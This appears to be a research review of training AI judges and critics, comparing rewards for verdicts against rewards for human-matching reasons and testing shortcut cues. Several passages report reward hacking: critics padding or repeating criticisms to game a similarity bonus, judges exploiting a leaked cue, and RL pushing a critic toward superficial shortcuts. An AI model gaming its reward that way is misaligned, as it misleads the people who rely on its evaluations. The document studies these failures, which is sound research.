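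The same reward model supplied the training signal and measured the result, so the experiment shows only that a critic can learn to help a generator write summaries that the reward model scores highly. Human readers would have to compare the summaries to establish whether people prefer the revised ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same danger in ECHO, where both the critic and the agent may learn to exploit the scorer's flaws if it is biased or incomplete.

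Developers can avoid judging revisions by rewarding critiques for matching human ones, but this requires people to write critiques. The science magazine has its editors' labels, so a developer could train a reward model on them and use it to score revised answers. But if the reward model favours a chain of causes, as the written definition of "insightful" did, the critic will learn to recommend one even for the answer about randomly spaced buses. The revised answer would then score higher even though the editors would like it less.

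## Correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons

Developers often have neither tests to check a revision nor human critiques to imitate, but they do have records of which of two answers people preferred. They use these records to train generative reward models, which write a critique and then choose an answer. The model gets a reward of 1 for choosing the answer people preferred and 0 for choosing the other. This reward improves the critiques only to the extent that a sound critique makes the right choice more likely.

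Lucky guesses can account for many of the rewards. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs. It writes sound critiques for 60 of them, which lead it to the right choice 57 times. Its other 40 critiques are worthless, so it is in effect guessing, and it gets 20 of those right. Of its 77 rewards, 20 (26%) went to worthless critiques. If the task were instead to find a whole number between 1 and 1,000, a guess would almost never be right, and nearly every reward would go to sound reasoning.

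GRPO, which compares several outputs for the same input, doesn't solve this. Suppose a model writes four critiques comparing the faulty `open_safe` with the repaired one. In two, it picks the repaired version because that version compares whole folder names. In the third, it picks the repaired version because the code "looks more professional", and in the fourth, it picks the faulty version for being shorter. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, averaging 0.75. Training then favours the critique about professional looks as much as each of the two that identify the hole.

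### How often the reasons don't match

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured the problem on HelpSteer3, a set of paired answers for which people recorded their preference and reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each model's critique matched the human reasons. When a model chose the right answer, its critique failed to match 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model trained on verdicts. On mathematics problems, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

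These rates depend on what counts as a match. The scoring prompt asks for the key arguments in each critique, meaning reasons that could justify the choice on their own. The scorer counts the arguments that both critiques share and computes an F1 score. When the paper turns this score into a training reward, a critique matches if its F1 is above 0.5. The paper doesn't state the threshold for the published rates, but Li and colleagues also use 0.5 when they reuse the measure in *EnGRICH*.

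For mathematics, the scorer compared the model's solution with a correct one and judged whether the reasoning was valid. A solution that used a different method could presumably pass, while a critique that gave other good reasons would fail. So the difference between the two tasks is partly due to how they were scored, although guessing probably explains much of it.

A mismatch therefore need not be an error. Suppose a person preferred the repaired `open_safe` because the other version allows "/safedir_other/x". Under the scoring prompt, a fatal error like this counts as the only point on the human's list. A critique that includes this flaw and two other decisive reasons has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is exactly 0.5 and it fails, even if all three reasons are true. Most of the unmatched AI criticisms in Kim and colleagues' data were true.

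To check the measure, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores agreed with 45 of the labels. With a sample this small, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%. If the measure wrongly fails sound critiques as often as it wrongly passes bad ones, a measured rate of 26% corresponds to a true rate of about 21%, and 44% to about 43%. If it mostly errs by failing sound critiques, the true rates are lower. The paper reports only overall accuracy, so it is unclear which kind of error is more common.

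The same check shows how much a human critique helps the scorer. When asked directly whether a critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 36 of the 49 labels, GPT-5 mini with 24 and GPT-4o mini with 13. With a human critique to compare against, GPT-5 mini agreed with 42.

Counsel found a similar share of poor explanations behind correct flags, about a third, though for different models and tasks. In that study, people read the explanations directly instead of matching them.

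*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* gives an example of a model being right for poor reasons. A user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. People preferred the second of two answers, mainly because the first never named the product and ran over the limit. The model o3-mini also chose the second answer, but it praised the emoji, the labelled options and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking whether they were. A larger model, o3, checked the length and noticed the missing name.

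Each of 19 models listed five reasons of its own, and the paper measured what share of the human reasons each model recovered. Even the best models recovered only about 40%. The score for o3-mini was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two chose the right answer about equally often.

### Fine-tuned judges as classifiers

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, argued that fine-tuning on judgements produces a "task-specific classifier", a model that sorts inputs like those in its training data into the labels it was trained on. They tested four judges that other teams had fine-tuned in 2023, then trained DeBERTa on each judge's training data. DeBERTa is a much smaller model that outputs a label or score and can't write a critique.

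| Test set | Original judge | DeBERTa | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (accuracy) | 82.4% | 81.3% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM (accuracy) | 69.0% | 72.3% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J (agreement) | 53.6% | 31.7% | 56.9% |
| Prometheus (correlation) | 0.864 | 0.835 | 0.742 |

DeBERTa came close to the original judge or beat it on three of the four test sets. It did badly on Auto-J's test set, possibly because it could read only 512 tokens and many of the items were longer. On PandaLM's, its accuracy was higher than the judge's but its F1 was lower. A model that can't write a critique can therefore do nearly as well as the judges on most of these tests, so a high score is no evidence that a judge's critiques are good.

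The judges also did badly when the wrong answer looked better, for example because it was longer or more fluent. The LLMBar test has four sets of answer pairs like this. On these sets, the fine-tuned judges chose the right answer between 17% and 47% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 chose it 64% to 77% of the time.

Changing the prompt often had little effect. When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain before giving a verdict, both kept their usual format and wrote no explanation first. Asking Auto-J and Prometheus to judge one particular quality, such as factual accuracy, mostly didn't improve their accuracy over their ordinary prompts. Huang and colleagues concluded that these judges had lost their general ability to follow instructions. However, Auto-J's accuracy at picking the safer of two answers rose from 72% to 87% when the prompt asked it to judge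 safety, which doesn't fit that conclusion.

A judge like this can still be useful on inputs similar to its training data. The researchers kept JudgeLM's verdicts on the half of the cases where it was more confident and sent the rest to GPT-4. This combination averaged 77.5% accuracy over four test sets, compared with 69.7% for JudgeLM alone and 78.9% for GPT-4 alone.

These judges were small and are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Even if DeBERTa matches a judge's score, the two may work differently, because different methods can produce the same score. To find out whether a judge relies on a feature of the input, a researcher has to change that feature and see whether the verdict changes.

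### A cue in the training data

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines judges that read the log of an agent's failed run and name the step that caused the failure. In one run, the agent says that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that the book wasn't there. To do the task properly, a judge has to compare the two steps.

The logs came from Who&When Pro, a benchmark in which runs were given a known fault by adding an instruction at one step that caused the agent to make a mistake, then letting the run continue. In 310 of 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text-based game, the log contains the agent's reasoning up to and including the faulty step, but none after it. This unintentionally allowed a judge to find the faulty step by checking where the reasoning stopped, without reading the log's content.

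Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on the benchmark's labels, twice each, and tested the four resulting judges on runs of other tasks. All four named the right step in 99.7% to 100% of runs, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. The researchers then moved the cue but left the fault in place. They had another model write plausible reasoning for the empty steps after the fault, so that the last step with reasoning was now the last step of the run.

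| Judge | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 97.7 and 99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 35.7 and 30.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.0 |

The added text itself made the task slightly harder. A simple word-based classifier, which had no information about where the reasoning stopped, lost 9.0 points. The moved cue therefore accounts for most of the fine-tuned judges' losses. As a check, the researchers also added a sentence to every step before the fault. This left the cue in place, and the two judges they tested lost no points.

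However, the judges hadn't learned the simple rule "name the last step with reasoning". If they had, their answers would have moved to the final step, but no judge moved more than 26 of 310 answers there. The wrong answers all fell after the fault, mostly towards the end of the run. The judges evidently needed the cue to find the right step, but didn't follow it exactly when it moved.

The larger fine-tuned judge still named the right step in about 64% to 69% of the altered runs, while GPT-4.1 did so in about 55%. So fine-tuning taught the judge something besides the cue, perhaps how to compare steps, or perhaps a second shortcut. The word-based classifier, which read each step separately, had found the fault in all 311 original runs, largely from common words such as "already" and "now". A judge could learn to use these words without comparing the steps.

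Any critic trained on planted faults might learn to recognise traces of the tampering instead of the faults themselves. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted faults with agents' own mistakes, a classifier that read only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the planted faults and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted faults and 54.5% of the natural ones. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since all the coding failures were planted and most failures in the tool-using tasks were natural. CriticGPT was less at risk because its raters knew the planted bug, and a critic that recognised only traces of tampering would have had trouble satisfying them.

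Xu and Gao's judges only had to name a step, so these results cover only verdicts. A critic that finds a step through such a cue would still have to explain what is wrong with it, and the cue would not help with that.

### Rewarding the reasons too

The method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, called RM-NLHF, pays a bonus for giving the reasons that people gave. The reward is

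- −1 if the output isn't in the required format,
- 0 if the model chooses the wrong answer,
- 1 + λB if it chooses the right answer.

B is 1 if the critique's key arguments match those of the human critique with an F1 above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The developer sets λ, the size of the bonus, between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5 and a human reviewer also objected to the hole, the four critiques of `open_safe` receive rewards of 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0. The average is 1, so training favours the two critiques that found the hole and no longer favours the one about professional looks.

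A critique gets no bonus if its verdict is wrong. The researchers had found that wrong choices on HelpSteer3 almost always came with critiques that didn't match the human ones, so this condition should rarely deny a bonus to a good critique. It also stops the model from collecting rewards for human-sounding reasons without learning to choose correctly. But people's preferences are sometimes debatable. If they preferred a friendly answer to a more accurate one, a critique that correctly defends the accurate answer earns nothing.

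Most preference data doesn't include human critiques. In this study, only 36,255 of about 164,000 training pairs had them. For the rest, a second model, MetaRM, read the question, both answers and the critique, and predicted the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have produced. The researchers kept training MetaRM alongside the critic because its predictions became less accurate as the critic's writing changed. When they gave the bonus only on pairs with human critiques, the critic did worse than with no bonus.

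The critic also learned to exploit the bonus. When the researchers measured similarity by recall, it wrote very long lists of criticisms to cover whatever a person might have said. Measuring by F1 instead discouraged this, but in long training runs the critic began to repeat the same criticism many times. The scoring prompt now gives zero to a critique that repeats itself.

The gain in verdicts was modest. Averaged over seven test sets, a 7-billion-parameter model was right 61.6% of the time with the verdict reward alone, 62.8% when wrong choices could also earn the bonus, and 63.4% with the full method. (The paper gives the last average as 64.8%, but this doesn't agree with the seven scores it lists.)

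The researchers tested the critiques by having Gemini 2.5 Pro edit answers, with instructions to make only the changes called for in the critique. On 164 programming problems, 87.2% of the edited programs passed with critiques from RM-NLHF, compared with 82.3% with critiques from a model trained on verdicts alone, a difference of eight programs. On 500 mathematics problems, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. Both results favor RM-NLHF, but they are weak evidence that the critiques became much more useful.

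*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a stricter reward. It multiplies the verdict score, 1 or 0, by a score for the reasons, so a correct verdict with none of the human reasons gets a reward of 0. Li and colleagues call this method RC-GRPO. The score for the reasons also depends on their order. Suppose a person gave four reasons and the model lists four, three of which match. At each match, a program computes the fraction of the model's reasons up to that point that match, then divides the sum of these fractions by four. If the matches come first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4 = 0.69. If they come second, third and fourth, it is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4 = 0.48. The model therefore scores highest when it starts with the reasons that people found decisive.

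Training on verdicts alone had lowered the share of human reasons that the model recovered. With the combined reward, the share was 37% instead of 25%.

### A rubric for every pair

Both of these methods reduce the human critique to a number, which doesn't tell the model which point it missed. In *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues keep the points separate. Before the main training, they use human critiques from 12,000 pairs to teach one model to write a rubric of one to five points for each pair, such as "Response A skips the last row of the file". They teach another model to compare critiques with the rubric and give each point one of three labels:

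- **Match** means that the critique covers the point correctly.
- **Missing** means that it omits the point or covers only part of it.
- **Incorrect** means that it says something that conflicts with the point.

If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each label, the score, called Keypoint-F1, uses

P = m / (m + e) and R = m / (m + u + e),

which combine to 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Suppose the rubric for two programs that average a shop's sales has five points. The critique correctly says that the first program counts refunds as sales, mixes currencies and skips the last row. It doesn't mention that the second program handles an empty file, and it wrongly says that the second program rounds incorrectly. That makes three matches, one missing point and one incorrect point. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and Keypoint-F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. If the critique hadn't mentioned rounding, the score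 would have been 6/8, or 0.75.

Keypoint-F1 only covers points in the rubric. If the critique also wrongly claimed that the second program deletes the sales file, its score would still be 0.67, because the rubric has no point about deleting files, whereas the ordinary F1 for claims would fall. Keypoint-F1 therefore rewards a critic for covering the important points and not contradicting them, but doesn't directly discourage it from inventing faults outside the rubric.

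The critic's reward has the same form as in RM-NLHF, with Keypoint-F1 in place of the yes-or-no bonus and λ set to 0.5. A right choice with the critique above earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 1.33, and a wrong choice earns 0. If all eight critiques in a group lead to the right choice, they all get the same verdict reward, but their Keypoint-F1 scores usually differ.

When all eight critiques lead to the wrong choice, they all earn 0 and the group provides no training signal. Li and colleagues then show the model one of its failed critiques with the labelled rubric and let it try once more. The prompt doesn't reveal which answer people preferred or that the first choice was wrong. If the new choice is right, the new critique replaces the old one. Its reward of 1.33 is 1.17 above the group's average, and the other seven rewards are each 0.17 below.

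This step partly brings back the original problem, because the method accepts the new critique based only on its verdict. A model that changed its choice by luck would also succeed. The researchers acknowledge that a successful second attempt doesn't guarantee better reasons. Keypoint-F1 still affects the size of the reward, but even a poor critique gets at least 1 if its choice is right.

The rubric writer also keeps learning during the main training. For the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, it gets a higher reward when its rubric ranks the critic's attempts in the same order as a rubric derived from the human critique. For another 48,000 pairs, which have only a preference label, it gets a higher reward when its rubric gives higher scores to the critiques that led to the right choice. Once trained, the critic works without a rubric.

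### Verdicts and critiques after training

Li and colleagues compared seven versions of two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. The table gives the average of their verdict scores on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| SFT on human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| DPO | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| GRPO, verdict reward only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.9 | 66.6 |
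| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitating human critiques made Qwen3-4B's verdicts slightly worse and Gemma3-12B's better. The two earlier methods for rewarding reasons, RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF, did about as well as GRPO with the verdict reward alone. RC-GRPO did so with less data, since it can use only pairs with human critiques and therefore trained on 12,000 pairs, while GRPO had 60,000. RM-NLHF did not have this restriction, and its advantage over the verdict reward was smaller here than in its own paper.

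To measure critique quality on HelpSteer3, the researchers had GPT-5.5 break each critique into separate claims and compute their F1 against the reasons people had given, using only pairs on which all the compared models chose correctly. GPT-5.5 also measured how often a correct choice came with a critique that didn't match the human one, as in RM-NLHF. With Qwen3-4B, EnGRICH did better on both measures than the untrained model, SFT, DPO, GRPO, RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF. Its critques were about as long as the others, so its advantage didn't come from listing more points.

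A more direct test of the reward for reasons is to remove it and leave the rest of EnGRICH unchanged.

| Model and reward | Average verdict score | F1 with human reasons | Right choices with mismatched critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, without Keypoint-F1 | 66.9 | 14.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, with Keypoint-F1 | 69.2 | 18.2% | 28.1% |
| Gemma3-12B, without Keypoint-F1 | 68.2 | 15.0% | 25.8% |
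| Gemma3-12B, with Keypoint-F1 | 70.3 | 19.4% | 17.1% |

The reward improved both the verdicts and the critiques. But even the best critiques had little in common with the human ones (F1 was below 20%), and over a quarter of Qwen3-4B's correct choices still came with a mismatch.

The human critiques alone did not produce this improvement. When the researchers stopped training the rubric writer after it had learned from them, mismatches rose to 23.0% for Gemma3-12B and 33.9% for Qwen3-4B, which is almost as bad as Qwen3-4B's result with no reward for reasons. The rubric writer also needed training on the critic's own attempts, including attempts on pairs that had only preference labels.

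The human critiques used in training and testing came from HelpSteer3, so some of the improvement may come from learning what its annotators tend to mention, as happened when Finkelstein and colleagues gave a model examples from one translator's reviewer. Li and colleagues also had two other models revise answers using the critiques, a test that doesn't depend on resembling HelpSteer3's annotators. EnGRICH led to larger improvements than GRPO, RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF. However, each critic first chose which two of eight candidate answers the revising model would see, so better choices could explain some of EnGRICH's lead.

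A model trained against a judge can score well while its answers get worse. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue (2026) found that a judge's wrong rejections taught models to refuse questions without lowering their headline scores. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) warns of the same risk with judges that prefer AI-written paper sections to experts' work.

Li and colleagues used four of their trained critics as reward models to train a small chat model. Before this training, the chat model followed every instruction in 84.8% of prompts on a test whose instructions can be checked objectively. That share fell to 83.7% after training with the verdict-only critic, 83.6% with the RC-GRPO critic and 84.1% with the RM-NLHF critic, but rose to 87.1% with the EnGRICH critic. On creative writing, which has no such check, the chat model's score rose with all four critics.

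## Direct comparisons of the three methods

To compare instructions, examples and training fairly, a researcher would give one model the same answers to judge and change only how it gets its criteria. Few studies do this. The EnGRICH experiments compared several kinds of training, and OpenAI compared a trained critic, CriticGPT, with a prompted one, ChatGPT. The study that comes closest to testing all three methods measured only verdicts.

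### Examples and training on the same models

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested three open models on 405 answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. People had scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The models scored the same answers without writing critiques. The researchers, at Microsoft Research, compared these methods:

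- Instructions alone gave a line or so on each criterion.
- Few-shot prompts added up to three human-scored examples for each language and criterion, or at most 36 scores in all.
- SFT used low-rank adapters and 5,683 human scores for answers to other questions.
- DPO, applied after SFT, used 2,935 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one.

The table gives each judge's correlation with people's scores over all four criteria.

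| Method | Sarvam-M 24B | Gemma 3 27B | Aya Expanse 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.011 | 0.08 |
| Few-shot | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.019 | 0.12 |
| SFT | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.098 | 0.13 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.107 | 0.13 |

On average, a few dozen examples did about as well as fine-tuning on thousands of scores, but the results varied by model. Examples were clearly better for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, and about as good as fine-tuning for Gemma. Only Aya clearly gained more from fine-tuning. Its scores had almost no agreement with people's to begin with, and the examples barely helped.

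The comparison also slightly favours training, because the researchers trained two or three SFT versions of each model and reported the one that did best on the test answers, while each model had only one few-shot version. Gemma's other two SFT versions scored 0.102 and 0.090, both worse than Gemma with instructions alone.

The researchers also combined the two methods, though only on Sarvam-M. They put three human-scored examples in the prompt of a DPO-trained version, which gave a correlation of 0.184. The paper presents this as its best trained judge, but untrained Sarvam-M with examples did equally well. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge the tie but point out that examples alone made Sarvam-M no better at judging completeness, whereas the combination improved its scores on all four criteria.

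Another of their experiments suggests that most of the improvement came from the examples. They trained Sarvam-M on prompts that each contained one human-scored example. With one example in its prompt, the resulting judge scored 0.106, the same as the untrained model. With three examples and no further training, it scored 0.177.

Correcting the scores afterwards helped less than it did for van den Burg and colleagues, who used a different method. Here, the researchers used human-scored answers to rescale the scores of a trained Sarvam-M. With 160 such answers, its correlation rose only from 0.136 to 0.144, and with ten it fell to 0.063.

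None of these judges agreed closely with people. GPT-5.5 reached only 0.123 with instructions alone, and the researchers didn't test it with the examples. It's unclear how high a judge could score, because the dataset merges its annotators' scores and doesn't show how well they agreed.

### Wider scores, similar opinions

Untrained judges tend to give most answers nearly the same score. In this study, the standard deviation of the three models' scores was 0.32 times that of people's scores with neither examples nor SFT, 0.62 times with examples, and 1.07 times after SFT. The trained judges' scores therefore varied about as much as people's did.

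A wider spread of scores doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Suppose an untrained judge gives eight of ten answers a 2 and the other two a 1. After training, it gives three 0s, three 1s and four 2s, the same number of each as people give. If it gives the 0s to answers that people liked, it has learned how often to give low scores but not which answers should get them.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured this by splitting the change in each judge's scores into three parts: stretching of the existing scores, movement towards people's scores, and everything else. Movement towards people's scores accounted for at most 3.5% of the change, measured in squared differences. For Sarvam-M and Gemma, stretching accounted for 17% to 30%. Most of the rest was reshuffling that brought the scores no closer to people's.

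The 3.5% partly restates how low the correlations were. The researchers treat two sets of scores as vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them is their correlation. A correlation of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of 85.4°, and one of 0.13 to 82.5°. Any method that produced such a small gain in correlation would change the angle only slightly.

Training also made some results worse, which the averages don't show. After training, the judges' accuracy scores varied about twice as much as people's, and the correlation for completeness fell from 0.134 to 0.079. A developer who trains a judge on several criteria should therefore test it on each one separately.

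Judges can also agree with one another for reasons people don't share. The researchers had five untrained judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, score 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people had scored every answer, so the researchers could compare agreement among the judges, among the people, and between the two groups.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
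|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, grammatical language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| No unsupported content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Meets the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On language and unsupported content, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. They agreed with people more on the task's requirements, which are easier to check. Han and Kim similarly found that rewriting criteria made judges agree more with one another but not with experts.

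Averaging several judges has the same limitation. On the task's requirements, the average of two judges matched a pair of human raters better than a third person did. On the other two criteria, even the average of all five judges did worse than the third person. The researchers extrapolate that adding any number of similar judges wouldn't close the gap, because averaging removes only the errors the judges don't share.

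### A short rubric, a full guideline and learned vectors

Sometimes a prompted judge does badly simply because its instructions are poor. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) compared a short rubric with the full guideline that human annotators had used. Four open models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, rated a shop chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The models returned only a number, so this study, too, measured only verdicts.

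The researchers also tested learned prompt vectors, a method that falls between instructions and fine-tuning. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. The researchers put 32 extra vectors, which don't have to correspond to any word, in front of the prompt. Training adjusts these vectors to make the human rating more probable and leaves the model's own weights fixed. If each vector has 4,096 entries, training changes only 131,072 numbers.

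A separate set of vectors was trained for each model and criterion, using 9,615 human-rated replies, and tested on 1,941 others. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement with people and is below 0 when agreement is worse than chance.

On toxicity, the guideline alone raised alpha from −0.40 to 0.76 for Qwen 3.5 9B and from −0.54 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, and it also helped the two smaller models. On bias and personalisation, it helped some models and hurt others.

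The short rubric was easy to misread because a high "toxicity score" sounds like a bad result, but on its scale 5 means polite and 1 means hate speech. Llama 3.1 8B seems to have partly reversed the scale, since flipping its ratings raises alpha from −0.54 to 0.39. The guideline states that 1 is the worst rating and 5 the best. That line could account for much of the improvement, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

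Adding learned vectors to the short rubric improved agreement in all 12 combinations of model and criterion, and also gave better results than the guideline. The researchers tried starting the vectors from random numbers and from the vectors of a short written instruction, and reported whichever did better on the test set, which makes the results look slightly too good. But most of the gains held up when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

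The size of the gain from the vectors depends heavily on the baseline. For Llama 3.1 8B on toxicity, alpha was −0.54 with the short rubric, 0.64 with the guideline and about 0.75 with the vectors, so better instructions achieved most of the improvement without training. Even random, untrained vectors sometimes improved on the short rubric, probably by disrupting the models' tendency to give nearly every reply the same rating.

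On all three criteria, Qwen 3.5 9B with learned vectors also agreed with people more than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did. But Janusko and colleagues gave the GPT models only the short rubric. The comparison would have been fairer if those models had received the guideline too.

The benefit of the toxicity vectors carried over to ToxiGen, a collection of short texts that don't come from shop conversations. With the vectors, Qwen 3.5 9B reached an alpha of 0.62 there, lower than on the chatbot replies but well above its result without them. The judge without vectors again had only the short rubric, so some of the gain may come from reading the scale correctly.

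For Qwen 3.5 9B, the vectors could replace the written rubric. When the researchers removed it and trained new vectors, agreement rose slightly on all three criteria, although they also changed how they obtained the rating. Llama 3.1 8B did worse without the rubric, with alpha falling from 0.75 to 0.58 on toxicity. The study didn't include few-shot prompts or low-rank adapters, so it can't show whether learned vectors are better than either.

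### Small trained judges against large prompted ones

Developers often have to choose between training a small model and prompting a much larger one, so comparing the two is useful. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the models also differ.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu et al., 2026) made this comparison for advertisements in chatbot answers. Annotators saw two versions of an answer, with the advertisement in different places. They answered six questions, such as which version read more smoothly and which they preferred overall, and could choose a tie for any question. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on these judgements with DPO and compared it with eight prompted models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often each model's verdicts matched human judgements on conversations held out from training.

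| Judge | Advertisement labelled as sponsored | Advertisement unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Best prompted model | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of eight prompted models | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after DPO | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The small trained judge beat every large prompted one, and voting didn't help the prompted models catch up. Much of its advantage came from ties. When the advertisement was unlabelled, the trained judge recognised 52.5% of the cases that people called ties, while GPT-5.4 recognised 3.3%. GPT-5.4 was slightly better at recognising when people preferred the first version (55.0% against 49.6%) or the second (65.1% against 63.3%). These last figures overstate GPT-5.4's ability, because a judge that rarely says "tie" will pick the preferred version more often. Even so, the trained judge had mainly learned how small a difference must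 be for people to call a tie.

The prompt told the models to choose a tie when the difference was minor or they were unsure, but it included no examples of what annotators considered minor. It also forbade step-by-step analysis, limited each reason to fewer than 15 words, and asked all six questions at once. Huynh and colleagues had found that older judges did much better with one question at a time. Ai and colleagues show that people's judgements contain information that this prompt doesn't convey. Their experiment doesn't show whether a few examples could have conveyed it without training.

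The trained judge's advantage also depended on the question. For labelled advertisements, GPT-5.4 matched people's overall preference slightly more often than the trained judge did (55.1% against 53.6%), but the trained judge correctly predicted which advertisement people would rather click much more often (50.2% against 37.5%).

### Predicting whether an idea will work

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve its results. The right verdict comes from running the changed program rather than from people's opinions.

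Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 11,000 critiques for the SFT stage. Each compared the original program with the proposed change on a set of written criteria and ended with a verdict. The researchers kept critiques whose verdicts matched the experimental result. If Gemini gave the wrong verdict in eight attempts, they gave it a hint that ruled out its most common wrong verdict and allowed eight more attempts. If those also failed, they gave it the result and had it write a critique supporting that result. For the RL stage, they used about 15,500 other changes and rewarded only correct verdicts.

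The trained critics did much better than Gemini on about 1,500 held-out changes. But the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of easy and hard cases for this test, defining difficulty by how much help Gemini had needed. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted whether a change would help.

| Model | All cases | Gemini needed no help | Gemini needed a hint | Gemini needed the result |
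|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 54.3% | 74.8% | 46.6% | 41.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, untrained | 49.9% | 54.2% | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B after SFT | 62.4% | 72.0% | 61.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B after SFT and RL | 66.7% | 72.4% | 65.4% | 61.4% |

So about two-thirds of the test consisted of cases that Gemini had already got wrong eight times, compared with only about 56% of the data as a whole. Weighting the three groups by their actual shares raises Gemini's accuracy to about 58% and the trained critic's to about 68%. Training still gives a clear advantage, of about ten percentage points instead of twelve.

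About 58% of the changes in the data were improvements, so a critic that always predicted an improvement would do about as well as Gemini and only about ten points worse than the trained critic. Some of the trained critic's advantage over Gemini may come from having learned how often changes succeed, which a developer could state in a prompt.

Bai and colleagues also used the critics to choose which ideas an agent should test. For each experiment, Gemini proposed 16 ideas, and the critic wrote 16 critiques of each to find the most promising one. On 20 tasks not used to train the critics, the average score was 30.4 without a critic, 32.1 with Gemini as the critic, 32.5 with the untrained 9-billion-parameter model and 34.2 with the trained one. Training therefore helped on new tasks too, but only by 1.7 points over prompting the same model.

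The written criteria still mattered during training. The researchers trained another critic to reason in free form, without going through the criteria. After SFT, the two critics were about equally good at predicting whether a change would help, hurt or make no difference (54.6% without the criteria and 55.6% with them). RL then lowered the free-form critic's accuracy to 40.3% and raised the other's to 60.7%. The free-form critic had begun to write shorter analyses and use superficial shortcuts.

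The study provides little evidence about whether the critiques were true. For about a quarter of the SFT data, Gemini was given the result and asked to explain it, and a plausible explanation may not be the real reason a change worked or failed. The RL reward didn't check the reasons either.

### Written reviews of papers

Most evidence on the critiques themselves comes from models that review research papers. In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 79,000 expert reviews from leading machine-learning conferences. On 400 test papers, the model wrote considerably more critical and realistic reviews than GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which tended to be too positive. Its recommended ratings were also distributed nearly the same way as human ratings.

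A matching distribution shows that the model is about as strict as people overall, but not that it is strict about the same papers. People and a model can each reject 70 of 100 papers and disagree about many individual papers. More critical reviews also aren't necessarily more accurate.

The prompted models in that comparison are also old. In the more recent study by Kim and colleagues, scientists rated the correct criticisms from prompted GPT-5.2 as more significant than those from the best human reviewer. Excessive praise was a weakness of prompted reviewers in 2024, but it isn't a permanent limitation of prompting.

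In their survey of automated reviewing, *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe overly positive and generic feedback as common problems with zero-shot prompts. They report that fine-tuning on ReviewMT, a dataset of discussions between authors and reviewers, substantially improved review and decision "hit rates". They present this fine-tuning as a way to make models write reviews in the required format, so the higher hit rates may have little to do with the quality of the criticism.

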